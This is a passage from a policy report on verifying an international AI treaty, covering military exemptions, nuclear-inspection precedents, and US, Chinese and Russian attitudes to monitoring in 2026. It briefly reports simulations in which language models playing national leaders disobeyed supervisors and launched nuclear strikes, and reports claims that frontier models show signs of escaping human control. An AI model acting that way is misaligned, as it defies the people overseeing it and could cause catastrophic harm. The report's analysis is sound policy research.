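Inspecting the devices for tampering is harder, because foreign inspectors can't go where the devices are. The Verifier could choose serial numbers at random and give the military 30 days to bring those devices to a neutral laboratory, so that inspectors couldn't infer the distance from the delivery time. If the military had altered 1,000 of 20,000 devices, a sample of 50 would have a 92% chance of including at least one altered device. The enclosures would need marks that nobody could copy, because otherwise the military could swap an altered device for a clean one before delivery. The military would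 also want to remove any part that had stored classified data before delivering a device. Nobody has demonstrated such an arrangement.

The parties also need a plan for a month when the message doesn't arrive. If the available checks can't give enough assurance, Scher and colleagues' draft requires the owner to switch its chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off. A defence ministry would be very unlikely to do this in a crisis. It might be more willing to move an equal number of chips from other classified work to an inspected civilian site until it could explain the failure. That would limit its gain from cheating without opening the classified site.

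For most treaties, the best arrangement is probably to exempt a small stock of classified chips from checks and require compliance statements for every classified chip above that cap. The smallest and most secret sites would stay closed, and the unproven equipment would be installed only at sites with enough chips to require it. But if the treaty's limit were as low as 10^24 operations, almost every classified AI site would need the equipment.

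### What earlier exemptions conceded

The nuclear inspection system has a clause that resembles a declared exemption. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections of their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty forbids them to make nuclear explosives but not to power warships with reactors, so paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard agreement lets a country withdraw material from inspection for uses such as naval propulsion. The country must promise not to make explosives with the material, keep the IAEA informed of its total quantity and composition, and put it back under inspection when it returns to peaceful use. The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

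No country has used the clause in more than 50 years. Australia may be the first, because under AUKUS, its 2021 partnership with the United Kingdom and the United States, it plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines from the early 2030s. Each reactor would contain hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, and the IAEA treats 25 kilograms as enough for a bomb. China argues that the transfer violates the purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Australia replies that the reactors will arrive as sealed units and that it will not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2021 that the precedent was more dangerous than Australia itself, since another country could withdraw uranium for a submarine and make a bomb before inspectors noticed. The risk is plausible because Iran told the IAEA in 2018 that it planned to build naval reactors.

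An AI treaty could copy paragraph 14's duty to report quantities and its promise that the inspectorate would not judge or see the military work. It should add a cap, which that paragraph lacks. It also has to account for copying, because a military could train a model on exempt chips and send the weights to a thousand civilian ones, whereas uranium in a submarine cannot be in a civilian plant at the same time. Any model that leaves the exempt chips should therefore go through the same checks as a new civilian model.

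The United States obtained a broader concession in its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than ordinary inspections do. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it didn't have to accept inspections, but in 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to them, partly to reassure countries such as West Germany and Japan that inspections wouldn't put their industries at a disadvantage. The protocol, which the United States signed in 1998, excludes activities "with direct national security significance" and associated locations and information. The United States alone decides what qualifies, and it can also use managed access to protect such activities. The Senate approved the protocol in 2004, and it entered into force in 2009.

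The exclusion did little damage because the Non-Proliferation Treaty already allowed the United States to have nuclear weapons, so nobody was relying on the protocol to find out whether it had them. An AI treaty would limit the United States itself, and China would be relying on the checks to detect American violations. An exclusion that one party could apply at its own discretion would then amount to a full exemption.

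The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, went furthest. It exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. If a system is also used for a civilian purpose, the Act applies. The EU's member states regard national security as their own responsibility, and according to the Act's preamble, international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. But the first binding international treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature a few months later, also excludes national defence. So far, no binding treaty on AI covers military uses.

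The word "exclusively" would be hard to apply to a data centre that serves both military and civilian customers. A regulator can ask what a product is for, but a foreign Verifier would have to inspect classified work to confirm that it was military. Paragraph 14 is a better model for rivals because the Verifier can at least compare a declared quantity with other records.

### Keeping AI data centres away from bases

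Where a state puts its chips affects how much an inspection can reveal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, recommends keeping AI data centres out of sensitive military facilities and rates this as highly feasible within one to two years. It also recommends keeping AI chips apart from other computers, because the power those computers use would interfere with any check based on electricity.

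When classified and civilian computing share a building, inspectors can learn about the classified work without entering its rooms. If the Verifier measures the power use of the whole building and of its civilian halls, it can subtract one from the other to track the classified hall's activity. Moving the classified chips to a site with its own power supply would prevent this. Cloud companies already run separate, disconnected data centres for secret work, so part of this separation exists.

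Keeping military computing in separate data centres could also protect civilian sites in wartime. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guard targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. But a separate military data centre is easier to recognise as a target than a few racks in a commercial building, so a defence ministry may prefer to keep sharing buildings with civilians.

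American policy has partly gone the other way. In October 2025 the US Air Force offered private developers more than 3,000 acres on five of its bases for AI data centres. Bases have spare land, and their guarded fences suit companies worried about theft. But a data centre on a base would be much harder to open to foreign inspectors later, and moving it would cost far more than choosing another site at the start.

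### Whether a military exemption controls the wrong thing

A treaty that inspects customer-service chatbots but exempts targeting systems may seem to have the wrong priorities. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* suggests nearly the opposite, a system that would monitor only military AI development and track each country's computing as inspectors track nuclear material. It cites simulations in which language models playing national leaders escalated conflicts, and some disobeyed their supervisors' commands and launched nuclear strikes. Those models are now old, but the results show why a country might fear a rival's military AI more than its commercial AI.

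The reply depends on the treaty's purpose. If it is meant to stop anyone from training a model above a certain size, a capped exemption only spares from inspection a stock of chips too small to train one, and the military is still bound by the limit. The limit would also affect what armies can deploy, because they get much of their frontier AI from commercial developers. Monitoring only the military would create a similar loophole on the civilian side, because a company could train a targeting model in an uninspected commercial data centre and hand over the weights. Help Net Security itself notes that a civilian model and a military one can look the same.

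This doesn't justify a full exemption, which would let the military train whatever it liked. It also doesn't help with a rule about use, such as keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, which the United States and China both endorsed in 2024. Such a rule concerns the software connected to a weapon, and counting chips or operations can't show what that software will do. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles could measure neutrons to distinguish the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, but an AI model gives off no comparable signal. *International Security Applications* considers putting guarantee processors into drones to confirm, for example, that a human has to approve certain actions, but it has no solution for an army that swaps in an unrestricted chip when war begins. Negotiators would do better to put limits on military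 uses in a separate agreement, so that doubts about verifying them don't undermine a training limit that inspectors can check.

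## Judging whether the great powers would accept monitoring

A government could believe the equipment works, win an exemption for its most secret sites and still refuse to sign a treaty. No state has yet let a rival monitor its AI chips, so forecasts rely on how governments have treated other kinds of inspection and on what they have said and done about AI.

### Why an inspection can reveal too much

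When two rivals both arm, they may end up with the same balance of power and less money, so both would gain from an agreement to stop. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such agreements are uncommon because inspectors who could go anywhere would learn how to attack the state they were inspecting. Without that risk, a state could let them in and remove all doubt about cheating, so the paper doesn't consider fear of cheating a sufficient explanation.

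Monitoring must therefore be thorough enough that secret cheating isn't worthwhile. It must also reveal little enough that the Verifier gains more from keeping the agreement than from using what it has learned to attack or out-arm the Prover.

Coe and Vaynman express the requirement for thoroughness as an inequality. Leaving out their discount for future gains, a Prover will not cheat secretly if

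[*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *sG* − *c*.

Here *s* is the chance that a forbidden programme succeeds within a year, and *d* is the chance that the Verifier detects a programme that has not yet succeeded. *R* is what the Prover loses if the agreement collapses, *G* is what it gains from success, and *c* is the programme's cost. Suppose *s* is 10%, *R* is 20, *G* is 100 and *c* is 2. The Prover will comply if *d* is at least 33%. If *G* is 200 instead, *d* has to be at least 89%.

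Now suppose the Prover can safely allow only enough monitoring to give the Verifier a 50% chance of detection. The two sides can agree when success is worth 100 but not when it is worth 200. AI could easily resemble the second case if governments believe that a short lead would be decisive.

The historical evidence is strongest for Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agency that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly to protect the regime. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Parties to an AI treaty could repeat that mistake if they assumed that every refusal meant cheating.

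Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because spies could watch a ship under construction for years. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to accept inspectors. The head of the British navy feared that inspections would expose the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning how few military supplies Britain had.

### Technology with too many uses

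*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. It depends on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

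| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles after 1970: satellites could check the limits | Warships: agreements relied mainly on intelligence |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". They studied 24 technologies and found only one agreement there, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. American and Soviet negotiators also tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused but could not work out how to show that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the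 Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting spacecraft closely enough to verify a ban could create "an unacceptable risk" to American secrets.

Nuclear plants were equally hard to judge from outside, but inspecting one reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but didn't raise any wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in inspections, which would show Moscow that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

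AI chips probably belong in the dead zone because civilian and military work can share a cluster, though Daley considers them easier to verify than biotechnology. Vaynman and Volpe's study doesn't test this, since it leaves out components such as microprocessors. They were excluded partly because states have had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of past agreements can't be blamed on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe also had to grade technologies after negotiations over them had succeeded or failed. The pattern they found is good evidence of a serious obstacle but weaker evidence that nobody can overcome it.

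### What a confidential verdict changes

A confidential verdict lets the Verifier detect more violations without learning more of the Prover's secrets. In the earlier example, a Prover that could safely allow 50% detection with inspectors walking around its buildings might allow 90% if only verdicts left the buildings. An audit room also helps distinguish uses that look similar, because its computers can read records that outsiders can't.

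In Coe and Vaynman's model, two sides would always reach an agreement if monitoring revealed nothing useful for war, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman consider using human inspectors from a third party, who would inspect everything but report only whether a state was complying. They warn that this would fail if either side thought the third party was biased or had been infiltrated by its rival, as the United States reportedly did in Iraq. Equipment that both sides can examine would reduce these fears, though nobody has shown that it would withstand a great power's efforts to defeat it.

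Hidden sites are a bigger problem. If a Prover builds a secret data centre and the Verifier has only a 40% chance of finding it, even perfect checks at declared sites cannot raise the detection probability *d* above 40%. Confidential verdicts therefore help most when satellites and chip records already make a secret site risky to build.

The model also treats arming as a burden that both sides would like to avoid. But a training run can produce a profitable product as well as a military advantage, so giving it up could be a sacrifice. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that their model does not cover limits that require states to give up civilian benefits. An AI treaty might therefore be less attractive than the model predicts, even with perfect secrecy.

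Daley argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A state restricts apparently harmless reports because it worries about what its rival could work out from them. The restrictions leave some doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the treaty use to demand more intrusive checks. That demand revives the original worry. AI makes this worse because software that can spot a forbidden training run may also reconstruct a laboratory's schedule, and a rival can analyse old reports again with better software.

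Daley's example is the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States and the Soviet Union discussed inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

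The part of this argument about inference is a reason to disclose less, but whatever device is used, legislators must still judge how much doubt to tolerate. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises the more basic objection that the details of enforcement don't matter until both sides are open to a deal.

### Russia: from refusal to inspectors at the factory gate

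The Soviet Union refused intrusive inspections for most of the Cold War. In 1959 it told the United Nations that inspections were necessary for disarmament but would reveal information harmful to security. In 1964 it rejected American proposals to inspect missile and space-launch sites, and talks on freezing missile numbers failed. It refused again between 1980 and 1983, when the United States proposed inspecting almost any missile-related site at any time as part of a ban on intermediate-range missiles.

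In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a class of ground-launched missiles and allowed inspectors into both the Soviet Union and the United States. Satellites alone could not verify the ban because the missiles were on mobile launchers that could move at night.

Coe and Vaynman identify changes on both sides. American officials had realised they couldn't accept their own earlier proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial methods. The CIA even recommended no inspections. The United States then proposed permanent monitoring at only one production site, with a sensor that, much like an information barrier, could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

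Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The factories held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but Gorbachev's government judged the danger of exposing them differently. This is encouraging because it shows attitudes can change within a few years. It also means better monitoring equipment alone may not persuade leaders who have other reasons to refuse.

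American inspectors stayed outside the missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement survived serious disputes. In March 1990 the two sides disagreed about how an American X-ray machine at Votkinsk should operate, and the Soviets sent out three missiles without letting the Americans scan them.

Russia's recent conduct is much less encouraging. In 2014, 13 years after inspections under the INF Treaty ended, the United States accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied the accusation, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START and withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. On AI, Russia maintains that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, and it has voted against UN resolutions on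 the subject.

Russia seems unlikely to accept foreign equipment in its data centres while it is refusing inspections of its nuclear forces. But it has far fewer advanced AI chips than the United States or China. Those two countries could start without it, provided they tracked chip sales closely enough to stop either from moving a forbidden project to Russia.

### China: broad principles and few numbers

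China's public language on AI risk has become stronger. President Xi Jinping said at the White House in September 2026 that countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). In November, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

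The essay matters because Chinese officials would find it easier to defend limits on AI if the Party's own journal had described the danger. But it doesn't commit China to any limit or to letting foreigners check one. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, also sees the two countries converging on the importance of AI safety. It relies partly on statements by the heads of AI laboratories, which are a weaker guide to policy than statements by governments.

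China's nuclear record suggests that it would resist reporting quantities under an AI treaty. It does not publish how many warheads it has. Chinese officials argue that their promise never to use nuclear weapons first matters more than numbers, and that the United States and Russia should cut their much larger arsenals before China joins them. Secrecy may also protect a smaller force, because an enemy can't be sure how many weapons it must destroy. China began nuclear arms control talks with the United States in November 2023 but suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

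In the 1990s negotiations on the test-ban treaty, China tried to make on-site inspections hard to start. It wanted each inspection to require approval by a large majority, and the final text requires 30 votes from a 51-member council. China also opposed letting countries request an inspection using data from their own satellites and sensors, but the treaty allows this. China signed in 1996 and has built monitoring stations for the treaty's network, but neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

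China has accepted regular inspections of its chemical industry since 1997. An international organisation carries them out under the same rules in every member country, which probably makes them easier to accept than a visit by Americans. These inspections are the best precedent for getting inspectors into Chinese data centres.

China has also shown that it distrusts American hardware. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' proposals to require location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote kill switches. The regulator published no technical proof, and may have acted partly to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

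China is unlikely to accept evidence signed by Nvidia's chips alone, but it could still accept taps and audit computers that it builds itself. Location data may be harder to obtain. Coe and Vaynman expect the same inspection to harm a closed state more, because outsiders know less about it beforehand. American companies publish much more about their data centres than Chinese ones do, so the United States would learn more than China from identical declarations. Russia complained of a similar imbalance over telemetry during the New START talks.

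China's position could depend as much on where the treaty sets its limit as on the monitoring equipment. A limit at today's level could leave China permanently behind, while a limit on the next generation of models might stop the United States from pulling further ahead.

### The United States: inspections for both sides, but no slowdown

American governments often demand inspections and then become nervous about hosting them. In the interwar years, officials thought inspectors would help Japan discover weaknesses in the Philippines' defences. A 1951 CIA report on disarmament noted that more thorough inspections would make Soviet concealment harder but increase "the risk of sensitive disclosures by the US", and it recommended limiting inspections.

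The United States later accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty, START and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but rejected the protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Senate also voted down the test-ban treaty in 1999, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. In general, the United States has accepted inspections when they applied equally to a rival, followed agreed limits and left it some control over access. An AI treaty could meet these conditions.

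The greater obstacle today is that the US administration does not want to slow down. In Shenzhen in November, President Donald Trump said he opposed strong regulations that would control and suppress "SI", or super intelligence, his preferred name for AI. "Frankly, I won't allow that," he said (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

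The US government has still delayed individual models for security reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These decisions show that Washington can restrain its own companies quickly, but they are weak evidence that it would accept a shared limit, because it acted alone and could reverse itself at any time. It has also fought Anthropic in court rather than let a supplier restrict military uses.

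The present administration might therefore accept equipment that checks China without restricting American development, but China would have little reason to agree. A system in which the two countries warn each other about very large training runs is more plausible, since both could keep building.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. The first meeting, in Beijing, led to government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warned that disputes over intent, access and verification could easily disrupt the talks.

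After the second meeting, in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. They agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from the Chinese government, except that it used the term "AI". Both sides expected the next exchange in November.

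During preparations for the summit, the United States had proposed a broader mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of significant AI incidents, with greater transparency. The announced wording mentions only a channel, which a government can use to explain that an AI agent has escaped from a test, but it can also stay silent. The summit produced a separate plan for a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

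On 19 November the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Trump said they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. On 20 November Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This is broader than the 2024 understanding between the two countries, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

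None of these announcements limits training or provides a way to check a promise, such as a declaration of chips or an inspection. The agreement on human involvement would be especially hard to verify because a human can approve a machine's recommendation without really considering it.

Still, the diplomacy has moved faster than many people expected. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (April 2025) listed a leaders' summit on AI as an option for the new administration, and AI has since featured in summits in both countries. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, July 2026) proposed a modest approach called "AI safety in parallel", in which each country takes steps at home. Such steps need much less trust than a treaty, but they leave each side unsure what the other is doing.

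Competition continued throughout. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Such controls slow China but also give it more reason to build a separate supply of chips, which American records would not cover.

### Calls for tools from laboratories and scholars

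On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. By 2 August, when Willison (2026) wrote about the letter, it had 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

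The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which they wrote the world lacks today. They did not ask for an immediate pause or choose a particular design. Amodo, which builds verification equipment and so has a commercial interest, interprets the request as a call for technology that would let the United States and China pace AI without simply trusting each other. That interpretation is reasonable because neither country could rely on an international limit it could not check.

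The letter removes one possible excuse for refusing monitoring, that the companies would never cooperate. Amodei and Pachocki are among the people whose secrets would be at stake. But no company has offered to let Chinese equipment into its data centres, and supporting research is much easier than hosting a rival's inspectors.

In November, Shih and colleagues considered the problem from both countries' point of view. They group the methods into three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Embedded evaluators would fit under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proof, and network taps and secure chips under infrastructure. A treaty could combine the approaches. For example, inspectors could check the seals on a tap whose records support a proof.

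The paper also calls for research on verification methods that both countries trust. The methods differ in maturity, and the paper argues that finding ones both countries can accept will take more research and testing, with government and industry involved. Doing this work first is sensible, because a device that one side has designed alone will look like a spying tool to the other. The paper has several Chinese authors, which is a welcome start on fixing the shortage of Chinese researchers that the Berkeley workshop noted.

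### Signs that acceptance is rising or falling

Leaders can endorse human control of AI while giving up almost nothing. Actions that expose a real secret, cost money or limit a government's later choices are much better evidence that it would accept monitoring.

| Sign of rising acceptance | Why it would matter | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese engineers attack the same device and publish the results | Both sides would learn which weaknesses they need to fix | Each could keep its best attacks secret |
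| Each country tests equipment at a civilian data centre in the other | Companies would be risking real secrets | It would show little about classified sites |
| The two governments agree on standards for chip logs, seals and one-way links | Any later treaty would need them | Industry might want the same standards for ordinary security |
| China funds its own taps and audit computers | It could check results without trusting American equipment | It might use them only for domestic regulation |
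| Verification becomes a regular subject of the official dialogue | Officials would have to prepare a negotiating position | The talks could continue for years without a test |

Scientists have tested ways to monitor treaties before. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. Two years later, the two governments measured an explosion at each other's test sites, and in 1990 they ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Daley also cites a group of scientists that spent two decades testing methods later used in the monitoring system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI policy can't wait that long, so Daley recommends short rounds of testing, starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. Each round should measure what a system detects,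 what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

A useful first pilot could put an American and a Chinese tap on the same cable at a small commercial data centre in each country. The sites could run an openly published model on artificial requests, so that a failure wouldn't expose anyone's data. If the taps worked, a second round could use a company's private model. Refusing even the first pilot would be a bad sign, because so little secret information would be at risk.

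Other signs of falling acceptance would include cancelled meetings, hidden tracking features in exported chips, and new AI data centres on military bases. New chip restrictions are harder to interpret. The United States and the Soviet Union restricted trade with each other throughout the Cold War and still agreed on inspections. But restrictions that push chip production out of sight would make a later treaty harder to verify.

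Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they define the "minimum guardrails" and ask their experts to find ways to check compliance, that would be the first official step from discussing AI risks towards verification.
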